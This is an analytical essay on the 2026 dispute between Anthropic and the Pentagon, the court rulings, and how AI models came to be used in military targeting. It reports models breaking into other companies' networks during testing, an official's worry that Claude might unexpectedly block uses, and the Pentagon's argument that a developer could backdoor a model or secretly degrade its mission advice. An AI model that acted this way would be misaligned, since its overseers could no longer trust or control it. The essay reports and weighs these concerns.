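On 26 February 2026, the day before OpenAI reached its agreement, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began the statement by writing that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. Planning and cyber operations go well beyond the warning and analysis that Anthropic had named in 2024, but Amodei presented them as achievements to be proud of.

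He refused only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said neither had ever been in Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later treated this as undisputed. The usage policy for Pentagon work had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", so the Pentagon was seeking to change existing terms.

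### Why Anthropic refused these two uses

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance even where it is legal. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but wrote that using AI to surveil the American public was incompatible with democratic values. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can piece together, "automatically and at massive scale", the personal data that the government buys without a warrant. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) similarly noted that the Pentagon can already collect anything from social media posts to concealed carry permits.

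In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic also gave a technical reason: Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For instance, if an analyst asked it to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, Claude could follow the links to the dealer's cousin in Ohio, then to the cousin's employer and church. This would create a file on the cousin even though nobody had ordered that surveillance.

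A company is not obliged to sell its product for uses that outdated laws fail to cover, even if, as the Pentagon can argue, Congress should fix those laws. A clause in one company's contract is still a poor substitute for a statute, because it doesn't bind other suppliers and the company may later trade it away.

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He thought today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. If such a weapon made 1,000 decisions a day and got 99% of them right, it would still make ten mistakes, some of them fatal to civilians or friendly troops.

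His exclusion of these weapons could be lifted later, because better models and better oversight would remove both objections. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. But he did not say how reliable a weapon would have to be, or whether it would have to outperform soldiers, who also make targeting mistakes. The military therefore could not know what evidence would persuade Anthropic to lift the exclusion.

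### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument, which Altman also made in defending OpenAI's deal, was that an elected government and its commanders should decide how to use AI within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, declining to sell a product for two purposes is not a military decision. That is a good answer when the customer can easily go elsewhere, but it was weaker in early 2026 because Claude was the only model of its kind on the classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal in practice limited what the military could do.

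In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official told Axios that both exclusions involved considerable grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. For example, a ship's defences might fire automatically at incoming drones, and one of the attackers might turn out to be a crewed speedboat. The ship's crew would have only seconds to respond, while the parties could argue for weeks over whether this was lethal autonomous warfare.

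Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the same complaint from experience. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would have to wait on the phone for the company's permission during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but granting exceptions by phone could have had much the same effect.

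Michael also argued that a supplier able to alter its model is an operational risk. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The claim about a change in mid-operation failed in the lawsuit because Anthropic cannot access a deployed model. The government then made a stronger argument, that Anthropic could secretly alter the next model before delivery to reflect its own moral judgments, whatever the contract said.

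This is hard to rule out. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but tests only sample a model's behaviour. A model could pass several thousand of them and still give slightly worse advice on the kind of mission its developer disapproved of. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, argued from the same uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the court had given too little weight to what happens when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

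However, every developer can alter its next model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was trust. A company that states its objections openly reveals that it has them, but also gives its customer some warning of where trouble might come from. Either way, the argument is a much better reason to buy from another company, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, than to punish Anthropic.

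### From the deadline to the designation

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The court described the private negotiations as consistently respectful. In January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. The public argument was rougher, and a source familiar with the dispute told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance to fight the company in public.

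On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

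Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They are not quite contradictory, because a military that depends heavily on a supplier has more reason to worry if it finds that supplier unreliable. But forcing Anthropic to keep supplying models would have been a strange response if Hegseth had really feared sabotage.

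At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. He called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

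The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two laws on supply-chain security. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more typically gives this label to companies with suspected ties to hostile states. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

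The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. Over a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the government's actions. The company estimated that if the measures stood in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related Pentagon clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars.

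### The raid in Venezuela

Before the break, news reports had already linked Claude to a combat operation. In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported in February, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation. The Journal reported that the military had access to Claude through the integrator Palantir.

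The reports did not establish what Claude did. It could have translated intercepted messages, summarised reports on Maduro's guards or helped to plan the route. These uses would have involved the model in the raid to very different degrees. The first two are intelligence analysis, which Anthropic had permitted since 2024.

The court record describes a related episode without naming the operation. In his memorandum, Michael complained that "during a time of active military operations" Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their terms clearly permitted. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplies operational support software to the Pentagon. This resembles the disputed account that Anthropic contacted Palantir about a secret operation. Both probably concern Venezuela, but the court did not say so.

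The record also does not show what the executive was worried about. The executive may have been asking whether the use was legal or moral, or merely whether Claude was good enough at the task. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it. The two sides therefore agreed that the contract allowed the use, and the Pentagon's complaint was that someone at Anthropic had asked about it.

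The Pentagon may have used Claude in military operations before Venezuela. In an order of 8 April, the appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). That phrase could cover a supply exercise as well as an air strike.

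### The war with Iran

The evidence from Iran is stronger. The United States went to war there at the end of February, just as Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulating battles. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relays a CBS News report, also based on sources, that the military used Claude in the war after the order. The order permitted this because it gave the Pentagon six months to stop.

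According to a Washington Post report, summarised by Paige McNamee for the news site Capital Brief, the military had access to Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that draws on vast amounts of classified data. Maven was providing "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" for operations in Iran. Two sources told the Post that the military would keep using Claude until it had a replacement.

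The military's use of Claude in the war is well established, because a named official supports the claim. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The claim that the military used Claude for targeting rests on unnamed sources, though two newspapers reported it separately.

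Claude's share of the targeting is much less clear, because Maven contains other software. For example, an image-recognition program might mark a possible missile launcher in a satellite photograph. Claude might then read forty intelligence reports about the site, write a paragraph on whether the launcher is real, and move it from ninth to second on a list. An officer would decide whether to attack. Scientific American similarly wrote that Claude summarises information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger".

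That is true but incomplete. If officers approve nearly everything near the top of the list, the ranking largely determines what they bomb. The Pentagon has not published how many targets Claude helped to identify or rank, how long officers spent checking its work, or how often they rejected it. Use also varied within the military. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a Marine colonel who said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven, in line with the department's new guidance.

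One strike in the war killed schoolchildren. When asked whether the military had used Claude in the strike, Amodei said he did not know. His answer is credible, since Anthropic can see neither the prompts on classified networks nor the monitor's risk scores. It leaves open whether Claude was involved, which the Pentagon's records could settle. Anthropic refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons because the model makes mistakes, yet the company had no way of its own to find out whether a mistake by Claude had contributed to these deaths.

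The reported targeting in Iran did not fall under either of Anthropic's exclusions. It was not domestic, and a weapon is not fully autonomous by Amodei's definition if an officer approves each target. Anthropic's general policy forbids targeting, but the policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions. The court's examples of what that policy permitted did not include targeting. Neither the government nor Anthropic has said that the military broke the terms in Iran. The most likely reading is that the contract allowed a person to use Claude to help find and rank targets, though Anthropic had never announced such a use.

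### The California judgment

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws that must be challenged in different courts. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under a 2010 procurement law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude, or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

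Lin's final judgment, on 27 August, again went mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it the prior hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin rejected this partly because of the timing. The restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for top secret work. Hegseth raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. In his memorandum, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

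She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress was thinking mainly of foreign parts and software with something malicious hidden inside. Before using the law, the secretary must decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered any. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors. Lin also held that the statute did not authorise Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

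The government raised a reasonable objection by asking why Michael kept negotiating if the designation was retaliation. Lin answered that the government was punishing Anthropic publicly for speaking out while quietly holding negotiations that might well have ended in a deal. The email of 4 March fits her account better than the government's, because officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have been close to signing a contract with it.

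Lin ruled on the penalties, and the government lost on nearly everything except Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Her judgment did not establish that Anthropic's exclusions were wise or that the Pentagon had to accept them. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The appeals ruling

The second designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it directly in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a university database's history of the case, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against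 having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Judge Katsas suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker might be enough to justify the decision. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth.

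The judges divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that the continued integration of Claude into its systems presented a national security risk under the 2018 law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

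The two courts considered different statutes, so the appeals ruling did not simply reverse Lin's, but their reasoning conflicts. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none, while the majority in Washington was willing to let the secretary act on uncertainty about the model and distrust of the company. Because every frontier model is unpredictable, that approach could let the government exclude almost any AI developer it had fallen out with. The approach has an advantage in wartime, when waiting for proof of sabotage could be disastrous, but it leaves a supplier with little it can say in its own defence.

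The designation under the 2018 law kept Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors build for it. It did not revive Hegseth's much wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic, which Lin had set aside.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings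 for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so those cases are weak support for the prediction, but they show that this court sometimes grants rehearings in cases of this kind.

### Moving classified work off Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, by the start of September. Lin's injunction suspended the designation three weeks later but still allowed the department to change suppliers.

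Replacing Claude was slow because it was built into many other products. Scientific American explained that engineers had to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Users also had to adapt, because each model has different flaws. An analyst who has spent months learning when to doubt Claude's summaries has to learn this again for another model.

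The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported him as saying that all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago". In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), Prensa Libre's Spanish version of the story, says the department had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data and had been forced to switch to other models.

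The accounts differ on how long Claude remained in heavy use. *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), a Russian-language summary from hronika.info, reports that the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said the military had still been actively using Claude to analyse data only the week before. If this analysis took place in Maven, Michael was wrong about the most important system, but it may equally have been part of the last 10%. The summary also says the Pentagon officially confirmed that it had ended its work with Anthropic's products, so by the department's own account the move appears to be complete.

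Michael called the transition "great". He said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and had reason to praise the replacements, so his remarks are poor evidence of their quality. But they suggest that models from OpenAI and xAI are now used in the system that reportedly helped to choose targets in Iran. Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake, "independent of" the dispute with Anthropic, by relying on a single model.

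One part of the Pentagon may have kept an Anthropic model. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed it with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports from about the same time that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. It is not publicly known whether the agency gave up Mythos in October along with Claude's other classified work.

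## First purposes and later uses compared, and why they differ

The label after each table entry shows whether it comes from a company statement, contract text or a press report. "Official" marks court rulings and Pentagon statements, which fit none of these categories.

| Company | First stated purpose | Forbidden at the time | Widest use permitted by late 2026 | Most combat-related reported use | Still forbidden |
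|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024: securing open-source software, preventing veterans' suicides (company) | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property (company) | "All lawful purposes" on classified networks (contract) | ChatGPT in Maven, task unspecified (press) | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions (company); the last two only where existing rules require a human (contract) |
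| Anthropic | June 2024: intelligence analysis to fight trafficking, expose covert campaigns and warn of military activity (company) | Weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations (company) | By January 2026: some intelligence collection, offensive cyber operations (official); about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work moved off Anthropic's models by September (official) | Identifying targets in Iran (press) | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare (official) |
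| Meta | November 2024: maintenance, logistics, cyber defence, planning operations (company) | All military use without Meta's permission (company) | The same uses, now also for allied governments (company) | No known combat use; some combatant command staff have Defense Llama (press) | All military use without Meta's permission (company) |
| Google | July 2025: computing and AI agents for "enterprise systems" (company) | No weapons ban left in its AI principles (company) | "Lawful operational use" on classified networks (official) | No known combat use; office work on GenAI.mil (press) | Mass surveillance of Americans, fully autonomous weapons (press) |
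| xAI | July 2025: custom national security models, health care, science (company) | Critically harming life, destroying property, weapons of mass destruction; no military clause (company) | "Lawful operational use" on classified networks (official) | Grok in Maven for missions including targeting (official) | The same general clauses (company) |

The evidence for Google's two exclusions is thin. It comes from 新浪网's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a Chinese repost of an April report by Japan's Kyodo News. Nobody has published the contract, so the exclusions could be as firm as Anthropic's or as conditional as OpenAI's.

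The evidence about Grok is better. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit over the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres in Mississippi. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) quotes him as saying that Grok runs in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military platform, and supports missions "including targeting". Stanley also said that American forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran, and praised the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

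Grok probably contributed little to those four days. Axios had reported xAI's agreement for classified work only five days before the strikes began, and The New York Times reported in March that the military was not yet using Grok on classified systems. Claude powered Maven at first, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War. Stanley was also helping the government argue against shutting down xAI's electricity supply, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. But by June a senior official had confirmed under oath that the military used Grok for targeting.

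### Who moved, and how long it took

OpenAI widened its permitted uses the most. Almost eleven months after dropping its military ban, it agreed to work on defences against drones. Six months later it signed a Pentagon agreement that covered warfighting, and eight months after that it accepted "all lawful purposes" on classified networks. By July 2026, thirty months after dropping the ban, it was publicly declining to rule out targeting.

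Anthropic relaxed its restrictions less than other companies did, but the military reportedly expanded its use of Anthropic's model further. Five months after announcing its exceptions for intelligence work, Anthropic put Claude on Palantir's platform for secret data. Within fourteen months of that, it was permitting offensive cyber operations. About twenty months after Anthropic announced the exceptions, the military reportedly used Claude for targeting in Iran.

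Anthropic had tighter limits than its competitors, but its model was closer to the fighting. The order in which the companies reached the classified networks explains this better than their policies do, because only Claude was on those networks when the war began.

xAI took seven months to get from its first agreement to classified work, and Stanley gave his statement less than four months later. Google signed its Pentagon agreement five months after withdrawing its weapons pledge, and the Pentagon announced the classified one about ten months after that.

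First purposes and later uses differ mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three companies began with terms so broad that they had little to add. Meta named combat planning on the first day, and its main later change, after ten months, was to let more allied governments use Llama. xAI offered to bring AI "to the frontlines" and named no military use that it would refuse. Google's announcement was milder, but the agreement it had signed already covered warfighting.

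### Harmless examples for a broad permission

The least charitable explanation is that companies chose harmless examples to make a broad permission acceptable. Sophia Goodfriend came closest to arguing this by telling The Intercept that the 2025 contracts cast doubt on the companies' "firm red lines". But Goodfriend was criticizing the companies' limits, and did not claim to know what they were planning when they gave their first examples.

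OpenAI's conduct gives the explanation some support. It removed its whole ban, although two narrow exceptions would have covered the two examples it gave, and one of those examples led to no known project. In June 2025 it described only the administrative and defensive work in its Pentagon contract.

The examples OpenAI gave in January 2024, though, look more like a defence put together in response to press coverage than part of a plan to win people over. OpenAI changed the policy without an announcement and gave the examples only after The Intercept had reported the change. A company preparing the public for military work would probably have started with the example about veterans. OpenAI also wanted to discuss national security work that it had not yet defined, which counts against a plan too.

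Meta does not fit this explanation, because it announced its most warlike use along with the mild ones. Anthropic fits it poorly, because its first permission covered only intelligence analysis and it kept its bans on weapons and malicious hacking. A company trying to disguise a broad permission would have had little reason to keep those bans.

### More reliable models

OpenAI attributes the change in its approach partly to technical progress. In its July 2026 principles, it described an evolution "driven by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". The unnamed source who described Anthropic's planned extensions in October 2025 gave a similar reason.

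There is good evidence of such progress in cyber work. Within a year, the systems in DARPA's contest more than doubled their success at finding planted flaws, and a company could reasonably let the military do more with models that had improved this much.

Improved reliability explains other decisions less well. When OpenAI dropped its ban, it did not mention better models and cited only clarity and the discussions it wanted to have. The Pentagon announced its award to xAI days after Grok had praised Hitler. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had broadly comparable models but gave the Pentagon different answers within two days. If reliability had decided the matter, the two companies should have agreed, at least about autonomous weapons.

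The Pentagon did not wait for reliable models either. In his January memorandum, Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" in order to move faster. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon*, Heidy Khlaaf pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies were fit to help the military design its safeguards. These incidents make it harder to argue that the companies relaxed their terms because they had the models under control, though they do not show that a model summarises intelligence badly.

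Safe military use also depends on more than a model's reliability. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, mostly students. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the Pentagon's preliminary findings that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, which fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that planners were producing targets faster than people could check them, and that Dario Amodei's emphasis on reliability is therefore too narrow.

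CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, is more favourable, arguing that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. CSIS supports the claim about speed well. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of over 2,000. But this comparison is of output, and the school is a reason to ask how much checking those 20 people could do.

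### A demanding buyer and willing rivals

Warren accuses the Pentagon of using its talks with other suppliers to press Anthropic into giving up its limits. The Pentagon's Emil Michael gave Vincent and other reporters a more innocent reason for using several suppliers in September, saying that the leading company might change every month or even every week. Both accounts can be true, because having several suppliers protects the military if one falls behind and also lets it dismiss one that refuses its terms.

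The Pentagon's threat to replace Anthropic depended on having alternatives. In February a senior official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, but said there would have to be "an orderly replacement". Within two weeks xAI and OpenAI had both agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

This explanation fits the timing of events in 2026 better than any other. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic for "all lawful uses" by the autumn of 2025, and Hegseth made such terms general policy on 9 January 2026. News of xAI's agreement came on 23 February. OpenAI agreed on 27 February, hours after Anthropic refused. By the beginning of May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies.

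Pentagon pressure explains much less about 2024. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon demanded that OpenAI delete its ban on military use, that Anthropic write exceptions to its usage policy, or that Meta open Llama to the military. That year, the companies were often the ones seeking business. OpenAI, for example, had teamed up with a contractor in the hope of winning Pentagon work.

Anthropic is the obvious exception in 2026. It faced the same buyer and rivals as the other companies and expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, but it kept its two exclusions. Pressure explains why every company received the demand, but each company chose how to respond. Google had also withdrawn from the drone-swarm contest in February, after the Pentagon had advanced it to the next stage.

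If the Kyodo report is right, the Pentagon was also more flexible than it appeared, since it let Google exclude, at least by name, the two uses over which the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The wording might explain this, because an exclusion that applies only where the law already requires it hardly restricts the Pentagon further. Trust might also explain it. It is impossible to tell without Google's contract.

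### Spread inside a military platform

A general-purpose model can also move to new tasks without any new decision by its developer. In October 2024, a few weeks before Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warned that no method reliably kept commercial models out of intelligence, surveillance and target acquisition. It suggested that the military might have to keep its AI systems separate from commercial models altogether. A lack of barriers does not prove that use will spread, but about sixteen months later newspapers were reporting Claude's part in targeting.

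Maven's design shows how this can happen. Palantir's Maven Logic tool lets users build functions powered by a language model without writing code. A staff officer could build one that sorts requests for spare parts by urgency. A colleague could then copy it and replace the requests with reports on possible targets to make a tool that ranks targets. Neither would have to ask the developer or sign a new contract.

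The military was also moving more of its work into the software that contained the model. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. CSIS estimates that Maven's users grew from over 20,000 in May 2025 to roughly 80,000. When an organisation puts its maps, intelligence reports and strike planning into one program, a language model first added to help read documents ends up alongside all of them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the same growth in military AI generally, from narrow image-recognition tools to systems that support planning and targeting.

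Ordinary managers can speed up the widening of uses. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official sensibly wanted them to learn the skill, but such an order extends AI use to every task the office has, and no company or contracting officer reviews those tasks individually.

Reports leave some doubt about how far the use of Claude itself spread. Defense One calls Claude an add-on to Maven, because the parts that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other components and does not directly recommend targets. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's report that Central Command used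 Claude for "target identification". Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude gathered and explained what other programs had found. In an account that falls between the two, a former technical chief of Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson, CSIS's source, that language models can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and find patterns in them over time.

Other models show that military uses do not widen automatically. Llama is the easiest of all to copy into a new system, but no public report describes its use in an operation. Gemini had far more military users than Claude, yet it has no known combat use either. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1.5 million daily users for GenAI.mil in June, though the Pentagon's own figures suggest that this is closer to the total number of users than the daily number.

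GenAI.mil is unclassified and much less connected to other software. An official complained to Vincent in September that it had no API, the connection through which other programs can call a model, and could not work inside an email inbox. A model's use seems to drift towards combat when somebody puts it on a platform where people already plan combat. Anthropic chose to put Claude on such a platform in November 2024 and announced it. Spread from there explains the later use in targeting better than the other three explanations do, because that reported use came while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's new terms.

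### Whether the companies misled the public

The companies and the Pentagon can reply that they hid very little. The companies announced most of their partnerships, and the Pentagon disclosed the warfighting half of OpenAI's 2025 contract on the day it announced the award. Two days before the strikes on Iran began, Amodei wrote publicly that the military was using Claude for operational planning, so anyone who knew this had little reason to be surprised that Claude also helped with targets.

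They can add that these decisions belong to elected governments. OpenAI argues in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* makes the related argument, from the military's side, that if a supplier can change its policy, alter an update or withdraw its service, it can change what an army is able to do. On this view, a company's first examples never bound the government, and citizens who dislike a lawful use should take it up with the people they elected.

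This is a good argument about who should decide, but a weaker defence of the actual record, because elected institutions also have to know what they are deciding. Warren wrote in July that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the classified agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". OpenAI accepts a similar condition in its own principles, writing that it should not deploy powerful systems if no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use.

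The companies also announced new partnerships much more readily than newly permitted uses. The public learned that Anthropic had allowed offensive cyber operations from an unnamed source, and later from the company's lawsuit. The Intercept had to sue to learn that all four 2025 contracts mentioned autonomous systems. Official confirmation that Grok supports targeting came from a dispute about a power plant.

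Critics can therefore argue that the early examples left the public poorly informed, without showing that anyone lied. In 2024 the public heard about software repairs, suicide prevention and combating human trafficking. A person could approve of all three and still object to a model that helps rank targets for bombing. That person had a fair chance to object to Meta's or xAI's plans, because both companies were fairly open about their military ambitions from the start. OpenAI's and Anthropic's examples gave much less indication of the later uses.

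People could object again at each later step, and some did, including OpenAI employees, but objections become less effective as the military comes to depend on a model. Olson wrote that by the time newspapers reported Claude's part in the Iran strikes, the tool was so deeply embedded that removing it would take months. The removal was still unfinished more than six months after the president ordered it.

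Describing a military use plainly at the start can affect which company does the work. Google left Project Maven, the programme that grew into today's Maven platform, after its employees learned about the work and protested. The programme continued, with Palantir taking over soon afterwards.
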